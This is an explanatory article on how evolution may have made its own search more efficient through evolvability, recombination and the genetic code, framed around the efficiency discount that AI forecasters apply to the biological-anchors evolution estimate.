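# How evolution improved its own search: recombination, modularity, the genetic code and the efficiency of natural selection

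## How natural selection searches, and why AI forecasters estimate its efficiency

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors and other changes in the DNA that offspring inherit from their parents. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and most of those that have any effect are harmful.

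Over many generations, these steps amount to a search. Mutation produces candidate sequences, survival and reproduction test them, and inheritance passes the successful ones to the next generation, where they can mutate further. "Search" is a metaphor, since nobody is looking for anything, but it lets us ask how many trials natural selection needs to reach a given result and whether another procedure would need fewer.

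Biologists are interested in how efficiently natural selection searches because the search may have improved over time. Sexual reproduction, the genetic code and the way embryos develop all affect how often a random mutation turns out to be useful, and all of them evolved. Some people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) use the computation that went on in animal brains over evolutionary history to estimate what it might take to build a machine with human abilities. The accuracy of that estimate depends on their guess about how wasteful evolution was.

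### Genotypes, phenotypes and landscapes

An organism's genotype is its DNA sequence, and its phenotype is the traits that result. A person who carries a particular one-letter change in both copies of a haemoglobin gene (the genotype) has red blood cells that can bend into sickles (the phenotype). The genotype–phenotype map is the rule, set by chemistry and development, that determines which phenotype each genotype produces. Here, the changed letter swaps one building block of the protein, the altered proteins stick together in fibres, and the fibres distort the cell.

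A fitness landscape assigns every possible genotype a level of reproductive success. Biologists picture these levels as heights over a space of sequences in which neighbours differ by a single mutation. Where malaria is common, for instance, a genotype with one copy of the sickle-cell variant is higher than its neighbours with none or two, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause serious disease.

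Selection tends to move a population uphill on this landscape. Computer scientists call this procedure hill climbing. The London Review of Books' *Climbing Mount Improbable* explains it as a game of "warmer" and "colder", in which the player takes a random step, keeps it if the answer is "warmer" and goes back if it is "colder". The game can end on a local peak, where any single step leads down even though there is higher ground elsewhere.

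The number of such peaks depends on epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on which other variants the genome carries. For example, the sickle-cell variant and a variant that causes alpha-thalassaemia, a mild anaemia, each protect against severe malaria, but people who inherit both lose most of the protection. Without epistasis, a helpful mutation would help in any genome and the landscape would have one peak. With enough epistasis, a population can need two mutations together to reach a higher peak because either one alone is harmful.

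### Two senses of evolvability

Evolvability is the ability of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that is useful to selection. Biologists use the word in more than one sense, and Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) sort these senses largely by timescale in *Evolvability*.

Over a few generations, how fast selection can change a trait depends mainly on the variation already present. Biologists usually measure this as additive genetic variance, the part of a trait's variation that comes from gene variants whose effects add up. Dividing this variance by the square of the trait's average gives the expected proportional change per generation when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. Pélabon and colleagues report a median of 0.23% across 1,665 estimates for morphological traits. At that rate, a trait would double in about 300 generations.

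Over millions of years, the heritable variation a population already has matters less than the variation its lineage's development can produce. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks, while the number in birds varies widely. A mammal population can therefore have plenty of heritable variation in neck length but almost no capacity to produce a viable animal with eight neck vertebrae. One explanation that Pélabon and colleagues cite is that mutations that change the number also cause damage elsewhere in the body.

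The idea that evolution became a better search is about this long-term capacity. A population that shrinks to a few survivors loses much of its standing variation but keeps this capacity, because the machinery that turns new mutations into traits hasn't changed.

### The evolution anchor and the efficiency discount

The best-known forecast to use evolution as a yardstick came out of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. There Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI, meaning software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. She counted in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one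 multiplication. The smallest of her totals was the computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, some 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest was the evolution anchor, an estimate based on the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The time is the roughly 600 million years since the first animals with neurons. The other two numbers are based on nematodes, tiny worms with very simple nervous systems. Nematodes alone contribute about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, more than the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ from seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each, and there were no humans for nearly all of the period. Cotra inferred that the average ancestor was tiny and used the nematode as a stand-in.

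All of this is rough, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that it counts the neurons but leaves out the environment that stimulated them. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate that environment too, just as a program that plays Go needs a board. Sempere could not say how much computation this would add, and the environments he considers range from a video game to a whole planet. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, instead took the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the rate a human body achieves. Their upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP is a little below Cotra's figure, and the two are close for quantities this uncertain.

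The anchor helps forecast AI only if human-designed methods are, in Cotra's words, "about as efficient as natural selection". She doubted that this was the best anchor and gave it a weight of 10% in her overall forecast. She also thought that engineers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations. Still, she kept the centre of the estimate at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation that the count might have missed, and accounted for possible efficiency gains with a long tail towards lower values.

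Other forecasters make the adjustment explicitly. They divide the evolution anchor by an efficiency discount, the factor by which they expect engineers to search more efficiently than natural selection did. The result is the forecast requirement. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned this way before Cotra. They started from about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution. They estimated that to replay all that in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. Cotra's later figure falls near the lower end of this range. Shulman and Bostrom then listed ways engineers could avoid evolution's waste and concluded that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

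Applying those three discounts to 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves 10³⁶, 10³¹ and 10¹⁶ FLOP. The last is plainly too little, since Cotra estimates that one human brain does that much computation in about ten seconds. The other two are still far above the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. The choice of discount therefore matters at least as much as the count of worms.

The size of the discount also affects the forecast date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of how the forecast has fared, Cotra expected effective computation (hardware and better algorithms together) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. At the faster rate, a discount that is too generous by a factor of ten makes the forecast about one year too early. At the slower rate, the error is nearly two years. These figures apply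 to a forecast based on the evolution anchor alone; the effect is much smaller in a forecast that gives the anchor a tenth of the weight.

### Four kinds of search

Arguments about the discount often describe evolution as "blind", and the word runs together procedures that differ enormously in cost.

- Blind sampling draws a complete genotype at random on every trial, and nothing carries over from one trial to the next.
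- Mutation-only search is cumulative selection on random mutations, with no recombination (the mixing of genetic material from different individuals into one genome) and no evolved aids to variation.
- Natural selection with its evolved aids runs the same loop in organisms that already have sex, a particular genetic code and a particular way of developing, all of which influence what mutations do.
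- Engineered search is whatever people design. They choose what to vary, what to measure and how to use the results, and they may calculate which changes would help before making any.

The standard illustration of the gap between blind sampling and cumulative selection comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting the spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 10⁴⁰. A computer typing a billion random strings a second would take about 4 × 10²³ years to type that many.

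Dawkins's program instead started with one random string and copied it repeatedly, with occasional errors. The computer then picked the copy that "however slightly, most resembles the target phrase" (quoted in Matheson 2009, *weasels clouds and biomorphs part i*) and bred the next generation from it. One run, reproduced in Bionity's *Weasel program*, reached the full line in generation 43. If each generation had 100 copies, that run would have examined 4,300 strings instead of 10⁴⁰.

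The program saves trials by rewarding each correct letter separately. It can in effect solve the phrase one position at a time, and trying all 27 characters at each of 28 positions takes only 27 × 28 = 756 trials. The fitness landscape is a single smooth hill with no epistasis. If the program had rewarded only the finished sentence, every other string would have scored the same, and cumulative selection could not have built on partial matches.

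Real evolution has no fixed target like the one in Dawkins's program. No organism gains by resembling a distant descendant; each variant has to do well enough in its own changing surroundings. Critics of Dawkins have emphasized this, but TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in an archive of replies to creationist arguments, points out that he offered the program as a demonstration of selection and never as a model of evolution as a whole. The arithmetic shows how much cumulative selection can shorten a search on a helpful landscape. It doesn't show how helpful real landscapes are, which depends in large part on the genotype–phenotype map.

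Too few creatures have ever lived for evolution to have worked by blind sampling. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed. A stretch of DNA only 67 letters long has more than 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and a typical gene is many times longer. Even if 10⁴⁰ creatures had each tested a different sequence, they could not have tried every possibility for a small fragment of one gene.

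Applying an efficiency discount doesn't require believing that evolution samples blindly. One can accept everything Dawkins demonstrated and still think natural selection is a poor optimiser compared with an engineer. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this view in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, writing that evolutions are simple enough "that we can calculate exactly how stupid they are". Shulman and Bostrom list more specific kinds of avoidable waste. Evolution selected partly for traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. They write that natural selection also keeps producing mutations that have been reliably lethal and makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations.

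That second complaint fits mutation-only search well. It may fit real organisms less well, if evolved features of their genomes and development already steer mutations away from some kinds of damage and towards coordinated changes. To take invented numbers, suppose engineers could reach a result with 10¹⁰ times less computation than mutation-only search, and evolved aids had already made natural selection 10³ times more efficient than mutation-only search. The engineers' advantage over actual evolution would then be 10⁷. Since the evolution anchor counts the computation of actual evolution, the right discount would be 10⁷, and the forecast requirement would be 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³¹. The claim to be tested is that evolution made its own search much more efficient, so it wasted less than the word "blind" suggests and forecasters should discount the anchor by less.

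## How selection can favour a capacity that pays off only later

The fact that a trait speeds up evolution does not explain why it spread, because a benefit that arrives a thousand generations from now does not increase the number of offspring that the trait's carriers leave today. If the trait also reduces their survival or reproduction, they may die out long before the benefit arrives.

The difficulty remains even if the variant does not reduce fitness. Wagner (2022) points out in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* that a variant that alters only evolvability has no effect until a further mutation occurs, and many organisms acquire less than one new mutation, on average, each time they copy their genome. Selection can therefore act on such a variant only through the later mutations it makes more likely. Biologists call this second-order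 selection, as opposed to first-order selection on a variant's immediate effects. Wagner considers second-order selection real but weak, in that it works only under restrictive conditions.

### Spreading along with a good mutation

The simplest example is a mutator, a gene variant that impairs DNA repair and so raises the mutation rate across the whole genome. Most of the extra mutations are harmful or have no effect. But suppose a population of bacteria has just entered an environment to which it is poorly adapted, so a fair number of possible mutations would help. A bacterium with the mutator is more likely than its neighbours to produce one of them. Because its descendants inherit its whole genome, they carry both the helpful mutation and the mutator, and the mutator becomes common as they take over the population. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It requires no foresight, because the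 mutator spreads only after the helpful mutation has occurred.

Hitchhiking requires the two variants to stay together, but recombination separates them. In a sexual species, if a rare mutator and the helpful mutation it caused are on different chromosomes, only about half of the offspring that inherit the mutation also inherit the mutator. That share halves each generation, so after ten generations only about one in a thousand carriers of the mutation still has the mutator. The mutation can then sweep through the species while the mutator stays rare. A similar problem complicates explanations of why sex evolved, since recombination also breaks up the good combinations it creates.

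Mutators often become common when bacteria that recombine little, such as *E. coli*, enter new environments. According to Wagner, their advantage usually doesn't last. Once the population is well adapted, nearly all new mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the mutators.

Selection can also favour a mutation rate that is poor in the long run. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes experiments in Avida, a software world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The experimenters held the mutation rate at one of 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, and let each population evolve for about 15,000 generations. A rate of about 4.6 gave the best final results and led from roughly generation 230 onward, but before generation 50 the lowest rate gave the highest fitness. A lineage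 with the best long-term rate would have had to survive that early disadvantage. When the mutation rate itself could evolve, it did not reach the best long-term value.

### Losing at first and winning later

A lineage can survive an early disadvantage if its competitors take long enough to eliminate it. *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from a long-running experiment in which researchers froze samples of the bacteria as they evolved. At generation 500, one population contained several competing lineages. By generation 1,500, the descendants of one had taken over. Woods and colleagues thawed two clones from the lineage that would win and two from lineages that would die out.

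All four were 13% to 23% fitter than the original ancestor. In direct competition, though, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

The eventual winners might have been lucky. To find out, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original population. The first beneficial mutation to spread raised fitness more in the winners' descendants, by 1.8 percentage points on average, but they were still about 4.5% less fit than the losers' descendants. By the end, after several such mutations, they were about 2.1% fitter on average. Some of the losers' descendants still beat some of the winners' descendants, so the original outcome was likely but not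 certain.

Epistasis probably explains the difference. Six of the 20 populations descended from the winners had acquired mutations in a regulatory gene called *spoT*, and none of the 20 descended from the losers had. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation, it gave a large benefit to a winner and no detectable benefit to a loser. The losers already carried a mutation in the gene *topA* that removed most or all of the *spoT* mutation's benefit. Mutation rate doesn't explain the difference, because four sequenced descendants of the winners had 16 new mutations between them and four descendants of the losers had 15.

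The same *spoT* mutation also raises the fitness of the original ancestor, by about 9%. In this respect the winners had only kept the ancestor's capacity to benefit, which the losers had lost through mutations that brought a quicker gain. Selection preserved evolvability here, which is easier than building it. This also required a large population without recombination, in which clonal interference (competition between beneficial mutations in different individuals) kept any lineage from taking over before the later mutations appeared.

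### An experiment that selected whole lineages

Building evolvability takes repeated rounds of lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent that can't adapt die out and those that can adapt replace them. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) produced lineage selection in the laboratory with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*.

They used two types of the bacterium. CEL+ cells overproduce cellulose and form a mat on the surface of a liquid. CEL− cells do not, but can live on a mat that CEL+ cells have built. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. A mat gives CEL− mutants a place to grow. A population of CEL− cells uses up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours CEL+ mutants because they can colonise the surface.

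Each lineage started as a single CEL+ genotype in a glass vial. After six days the researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for CEL− colonies. If they found any, they used one to start a fresh vial, and after three days they looked for CEL+ colonies in the same way. Because every vial began with only one type, the lineage had to produce the other type by new mutation each time. A lineage that failed to do so went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. The experiment had four metapopulations, each a group of eight competing lineages.

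A mutator took over in groups A and C, with genome-wide mutation rates about 300 and 350 times the original. Group D died out at the 48th transition. Group B lasted until the researchers stopped the experiment after 80 transitions, and its genome-wide mutation rate had not changed.

Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in group B, in 84 different genes, and worked out their order. Many led to dead ends. A lineage can become CEL−, for example, by losing its machinery for making cellulose, but it then has trouble becoming CEL+ again. Over time, mutations in one regulatory gene caused a growing share of the transitions, and they accounted for 306 of the 520 overall. In 186 of these, the mutation added or removed a copy of the same seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC.

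Adding or removing this sequence works as a switch because cells read genes three letters at a time. Seven extra letters shift the grouping of all the letters after them, so the cell can no longer make a working protein from the gene. That protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Without the protein, the molecule builds up and the cell becomes CEL+. Removing the extra copy restores the protein, and the cell becomes CEL− again.

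Repeated sequences also mutate unusually often. When the two strands of DNA separate briefly, they can rejoin misaligned by one repeat, and the cell then adds or drops a copy. The rate of such errors in the gene was about 450 times the original rate with two copies of the sequence, and more than 10,000 times with six. The rest of the genome kept its normal mutation rate, so these bacteria avoided most of the harm that a mutator causes.

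The way this switch evolved answers the objection about foresight. Before the switch became common, the gene had accumulated 24 mutations, each of which changed the bacterium to the type it needed to be at the time. Some damaged the protein, and others compensated by increasing the gene's transcription, eventually to 30 times the original level. Heavily transcribed DNA mutates more, which made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Every step therefore benefited individual cells immediately. But many different mutations could provide the same immediate benefit, and they differed in how easily they let a lineage switch back. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times more likely to survive the next transition than those that inherited any other mutation. As the repeat spread, extinctions in group B fell from 26% to 10% per transition.

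In a harder follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy of the sequence, cut the population size 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those died out at the second. The survivors had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

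In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey describes the result as evolution gaining "what appears to be 'foresight'". The experimental design made this possible by strictly alternating the same two targets, so a solution that had worked before was certain to be useful again. The researchers also refilled every empty place with a surviving lineage, and without that rule all four groups would have died out early. Barnett and colleagues call the regime "contrived" and think conditions this strict are probably uncommon in nature.

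The bacteria never had to produce a type that was new to their lineage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that lineage selection can build a fast route between two familiar states, but very little evidence that it can build a general capacity for novelty. One modest hint of a wider benefit is that 19 of the 91 switches to CEL− made through the repeat came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 10 of the 167 made in other ways. The likely reason is that lineages that switched early had more time left to adapt to other features of the vial. Some of these extra mutations raised fitness, and two of them together raised it by about 40% in CEL+ cells. It is unclear how often any of this would happen again, since only one group in four evolved the repeat.

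### Environments that come back

Disease-causing bacteria naturally face something like Barnett's regime. A host's immune system learns to attack one version of a bacterium's surface, so the lineage survives only if some descendants have a different surface, and the same thing happens in the next host. Many of these bacteria have contingency loci, which are mutation-prone stretches of DNA, often with short repeats, in genes that affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. The switch in group B works in the same way.

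It is hard to show that selection favoured such a system for the variation it produces, because the genes involved usually have other uses. *Evolution can select for evolvability* (2013) describes a way around this problem in the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. The bacterium has a surface protein called VlsE and a set of silent DNA cassettes that store alternative sequences for it. The cassettes have no known function of their own, so selection could not have acted on them directly. The researchers therefore treated diversity among the cassettes as a record of past selection for a more changeable protein. The benefit comes during an infection, which makes second-order selection much easier than it would be for a benefit millions of years away.

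Computer experiments can vary how often an environment returns. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida to evolve populations of up to 22,500 programs, each 100 instructions long. There were two environments, and each rewarded some logical tasks and penalised tasks that the other rewarded. Some populations stayed in one environment, some alternated between the two about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, and others faced randomly changing combinations of rewards.

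After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the commonest program from each population and made every possible change of one or two instructions, which gave more than three million mutants per program. They then counted the mutants that were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median counts were:

| Environment during evolution | Mutants suited to the opposite environment |
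|---|---|
| Constant (environment A) | 1 |
| Random changes | 16 |
| Alternating every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating every 30 generations | about 45,800 |

Under the 30-generation cycle, about 1.5% of all one- and two-step mutants had the right phenotype for the other environment. These populations had moved to regions of genotype space where the two phenotypes lie close together. They also adapted faster than the others when the researchers changed the speed of the cycle.

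When the mutation rate was fixed, this advantage did not carry over to new problems. Kumawat and colleagues tested the populations on 127 tasks that none had met before, and a history of alternating environments made no significant difference. In a second set of runs, where the mutation rate could also evolve, programs from the 30-generation cycle went on to perform a median of about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from the 3-generation cycle. Giving these evolved mutation rates to the fixed-rate programs reproduced the differences. The improvement on new problems therefore came from a higher mutation rate, a much cruder aid than a genome arranged so that mutations tend to be useful.

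In these runs, a changing environment mainly stopped selection from driving the mutation rate down. Starting from 0.001 mutations per instruction copied, the rate stayed near 0.0009 under the 30-generation cycle but fell to about 0.000007 in a constant environment. When the rate started at 0.0001, it rose to not quite double that value.

Kumawat and colleagues note several limits. Their programs did not reproduce sexually and could not sense their surroundings, and they used penalties to stop generalists from doing well in both environments. Sensing matters because an animal that can grow a thicker coat in winter has less need of mutations that switch it between summer and winter forms. A population's history and starting point may also matter. The University of Vermont's *One and done not enough* reports a later simulation study in which both shaped how populations evolved in variable environments.

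### Immediate benefits with a useful side effect

Evolvability is much easier to explain when the variant that raises it also helps its carrier immediately. Wagner describes a test in which experimenters repeatedly mutated a yellow fluorescent protein inside *E. coli*. For four rounds, some populations were under strong selection for yellow light, with only the brightest 20% of cells surviving, while others were under weak selection or none. All the populations then went through four rounds of intense selection for green light.

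The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow fluorescence evolved green fluorescence fastest and furthest. They had acquired mutations that helped the protein fold correctly, which immediately made the cells brighter. Better folding also made the protein more tolerant of further mutations, including those that led towards green. According to Wagner, this tolerance accounted for more than 75% of each mutation's benefit to adaptation, so he doesn't regard the gain in evolvability as a mere by-product of selection for brightness. Still, the experiment shows that selection for another trait can also increase evolvability.

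Extra copies of a gene can also bring an immediate benefit while making later improvements more likely. In one experiment, *Salmonella* bacteria depended on a single enzyme to do two jobs, one of which it did badly. Extra copies of the gene helped the bacteria immediately by increasing the amount of enzyme they made. They also provided more places for useful mutations to occur, while other copies continued to do the original job. Within 3,000 generations, some copies had become efficient at the job the enzyme had initially done badly.

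Nobody knows how common these double benefits are, and changes that increase evolvability often have immediate disadvantages. Extra DNA takes resources to maintain and use. Wagner cites one estimate that every thousand duplicated letters of DNA lowers fitness in *E. coli* by 0.15%, and another that almost 99% of DNA duplications in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* are harmful. Many mutations that stabilise a protein also make it work less well.

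Evolvability might also increase without pressure to adapt. An abstract quoted in the forum thread *The Evolution of Evolvability* describes simulations in which lineages that readily change form are more likely to found new niches. Their descendants multiply in those niches, so evolvable lineages become a growing share of the total without outcompeting others.

### Lynch's objection

Michael Lynch, a population geneticist, argues that biologists are too quick to see adaptation in features like these. *The Proper Role of Population Genetics in Modern Evolutionary Theory* (Pigliucci 2008) sets out Lynch's case and disputes it. One of the nine "myths" about evolution that Lynch lists is that natural selection promotes the ability to evolve. He finds no evidence for this claim and attributes differences in that ability to the larger genomes and longer generations that came with the transition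 to multicellular life.

His argument depends on genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are. Selection can remove a harmful variant only if the harm is large compared with the effects of drift, which are stronger in small populations. As a rough rule, the variant must lower fitness by at least about one divided by the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). Selection can therefore act against a variant that lowers fitness by one part in a million in a population with an effective size of 100 million, but in one of 10,000 the variant spreads or disappears almost entirely by chance.

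The genes of animals and plants contain introns, which the cell cuts out before making a protein, and many regulatory sequences. Because of these additions, a mutation can damage them in two to three times as many places as it can damage bacterial genes. In Lynch's view, such slightly harmful additions accumulated because the populations were too small for selection to remove them. They may later have made complex gene regulation possible, but on this view that was not why they spread.

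Complexity can also accumulate through steps that bring no advantage, as Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*. Suppose one protein happens to stick to another without helping it. The second protein then acquires a mutation that would have ruined its shape if the first were not holding it in place. The cell now needs both proteins but is no better off than before. Anyone who saw only the final arrangement might assume that selection had favoured it for some benefit.

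Pigliucci accepts that drift probably explains much of this genome architecture. He denies that this explanation automatically extends to bodies and behaviour, because the route from genome to phenotype is complex. He also objects to Lynch's rule that "simpler nonadaptive models must be shown to be inadequate" before anyone may appeal to selection. He argues that neither drift nor selection should be the default explanation, and that biologists should compare how well each fits the evidence. He adds that many of the researchers Lynch criticises treat selection for evolvability as an open question, and that bacterial mutators already show such selection in some cases.

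The experiments by Woods and Barnett, which appeared after Lynch made his case, supply direct evidence that he said was missing, but for microbes and not for animals and plants. Bacteria have enormous populations and recombine little, and in these experiments the benefit came after anything from one transition to a few hundred generations. Animals have smaller populations and usually recombine every generation, and the features that might make their development more evolvable would have to bring their benefit over far longer periods. Lynch's doubts remain strongest there, and others share them. *Evolutionary Biology*, a survey of the field's core theory, lists sceptics from Barton and Partridge in 2000 to Charlesworth and colleagues in 2017. Pélabon and colleagues still consider it unsettled how far selection, as opposed to the structure of development itself, has shaped the genotype–phenotype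 map. Each case has to be argued separately, including the robustness of the genetic code and the origin of modules.

A feature can speed up evolution's search even if it didn't evolve for the sake of evolvability. Pigliucci argues, against Lynch, that evolvability affects how a lineage evolves next even if it is mostly a by-product. Pélabon and colleagues give a possible example in cichlids, a family of fish with very diverse ways of feeding. Changes in development let the upper and lower jaws in a cichlid's throat move independently. Whatever caused those changes, they may explain why the feeding apparatus varies so much more in cichlids than in the sunfish family.

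## How sexual recombination speeds adaptation

Most species recombine in some way, and animals and plants do so through sex. Paired chromosomes swap matching segments at points called crossovers, each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from every pair, and fertilisation joins an egg and a sperm from two parents. The offspring can carry a combination of variants that no ancestor had, even without new mutations. Biologists can test quite directly how recombination affects the speed of adaptation, because some species, such as yeast, can reproduce with or without sex.

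### Two mutations, with and without sex

In the early 1930s the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller each argued that sex lets a population collect beneficial mutations in parallel instead of one after another.

In a hypothetical population of a million single-celled organisms, each with one set of chromosomes, mutations A and B each raise reproduction by 2%. Each mutation arises once in ten million births, or about once every ten generations. Most new copies disappear by chance while still rare. A beneficial mutation escapes this with a probability of about twice its advantage, here 4%, so a copy that goes on to spread appears about once every 250 generations for A, and equally often for B.

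Suppose a successful mutation A appears first and a successful mutation B appears 250 generations later. A takes roughly 500 generations to spread to half the population. When B appears, fewer than one cell in a hundred has A, so B almost certainly arises in a cell without it.

Without sex, the descendants of that B cell compete with those of the A cell. A cell with both mutations can appear only if B arises again in a descendant of the A cell, or A in a descendant of the B cell. This is unlikely until one of the mutations is common. It therefore takes about 500 generations for A to spread, another 250 for a successful B to arise in an A carrier, and 500 more for the pair to spread, for a total of about 1,250.

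In a sexual population, an A carrier and a B carrier can produce offspring with both mutations. Once each mutation has reached a tenth of the population, about one mating in 50 is between an A carrier and a B carrier. If the mutations are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the offspring from these matings inherit both, or about 5,000 per generation. At the same stage in the asexual population, mutation would produce a cell with both only about once every 50 generations. With sex, B can spread independently of A, and both are common after about 750 generations.

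Sex produces the combination about 250,000 times as often but shortens the whole process by only 40%, because each mutation still has to spread. The reduction is larger when more than two beneficial mutations are available at once.

In a population of 10,000, sex would hardly matter. A successful copy of each mutation would appear only about once every 25,000 generations and take about 300 generations to reach half the population, so A would nearly always finish spreading before B arose. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) likewise states that recombination does not affect the rate of adaptation in small populations but raises it substantially in large ones.

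### Interference between mutations

The contest between the A and B lineages is called clonal interference. In a large asexual population, many beneficial mutations may be spreading at once, and most die out because another lineage has a better mutation or more beneficial mutations. *From clonal interference to Poissonian interacting trajectories* (2024) traces the mathematics of this slowdown in adaptation to the biologists Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski.

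Clonal interference reduces the benefit of a large population. When beneficial mutations are rare, doubling the population doubles the rate at which they accumulate. Once they are common, most of the extra mutations arise in individuals whose descendants will die out anyway. Only mutations in the few fittest individuals have much chance of lasting, and the rate of adaptation grows roughly with the logarithm of population size, so each tenfold increase in the population adds about the same amount to the rate.

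Without recombination, a harmful mutation can also spread if it shares a genome with a beneficial one. Suppose a mutation with a 5% advantage arises in a genome that already carries one with a 3% disadvantage. Selection can act only on the net advantage of 2%, so if the genome takes over, the harmful mutation hitchhikes with it. If the disadvantage were 6%, the beneficial mutation would probably die out with its genome. Recombination can put the two mutations into different offspring, which Goddard, in *Sex accelerates adaptation*, compares to plucking "rubies from rubbish". Selection can then keep the beneficial mutation and remove the harmful one.

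Selection on one part of a genome makes selection on neighbouring parts less effective, because offspring tend to inherit the parts together. Biologists call this the Hill–Robertson effect. Clonal interference and hitchhiking are its extreme forms, in which offspring inherit the whole genome as a unit.

Interference can severely harm a population if the environment keeps changing. In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) modelled a population in which the best value of a trait shifts at a steady speed. Earlier equations assumed an infinite population, which always contains some individuals with the ideal trait. If the population is asexual, everyone alive later descends from them. A finite population can lose those individuals. In their simulations, finite sexual populations did about as well as the equations predicted, but finite asexual populations collapsed under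 slower environmental change than predicted.

According to the main term of their formula, the logarithm of the population size needed to keep the ideal trait is proportional to the square of the speed of change. If 10,000 asexual individuals are enough at one speed, a speed 50% higher requires about a billion. The unexpected collapse did not occur in simulations with larger mutational steps, so asexual populations do not always suffer it.

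### How fast a sexual population can adapt

Recombination reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, because it rarely separates mutations that are close together on a chromosome. In *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, Weissman and Barton (2012) calculated how much the remaining interference slows adaptive substitution, the spread of beneficial mutations to the whole population.

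Their starting point is the rate without any interference:

baseline rate = N × U × 2s

N is the number of genomes in the population, U is the number of new beneficial mutations per genome per generation, and s is the advantage each mutation gives. The factor 2s is the chance that a new mutation escapes early loss, as in the example above. With a million genomes, one beneficial mutation per 100,000 births and a 1% advantage, the baseline is 0.2 substitutions per generation, or one every five generations.

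The amount of interference depends on how closely these substitutions are packed along the chromosomes. Geneticists measure this kind of distance in Morgans. A stretch one Morgan long has one crossover per generation on average, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of that. If λ₀ is the baseline rate per Morgan, Weissman and Barton's approximation for the actual rate per Morgan, λ, is:

λ = λ₀ / (1 + 2λ₀)

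When λ₀ is small, the denominator is close to one and interference hardly matters. As λ₀ grows, λ approaches half a substitution per Morgan per generation, or one per centimorgan every 200 generations.

This limit does not depend on how beneficial the mutations are, because two effects cancel. A mutation with a larger advantage spreads faster, so it interferes with other mutations for less time. But recombination also has less time to separate it from its neighbours, so it interferes over a longer stretch of chromosome.

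The human genetic map is roughly 35 Morgans long. For a genome of that length, the formula gives:

| Baseline rate per Morgan | Rate with interference, per Morgan | Substitutions per generation, whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.495 | 17 |

The limit for the whole genome is 17.5 substitutions per generation. This counts substitutions, not the bits of information that selection adds. A thousandfold increase in the baseline, from the first row to the last, raises the actual rate only about elevenfold.

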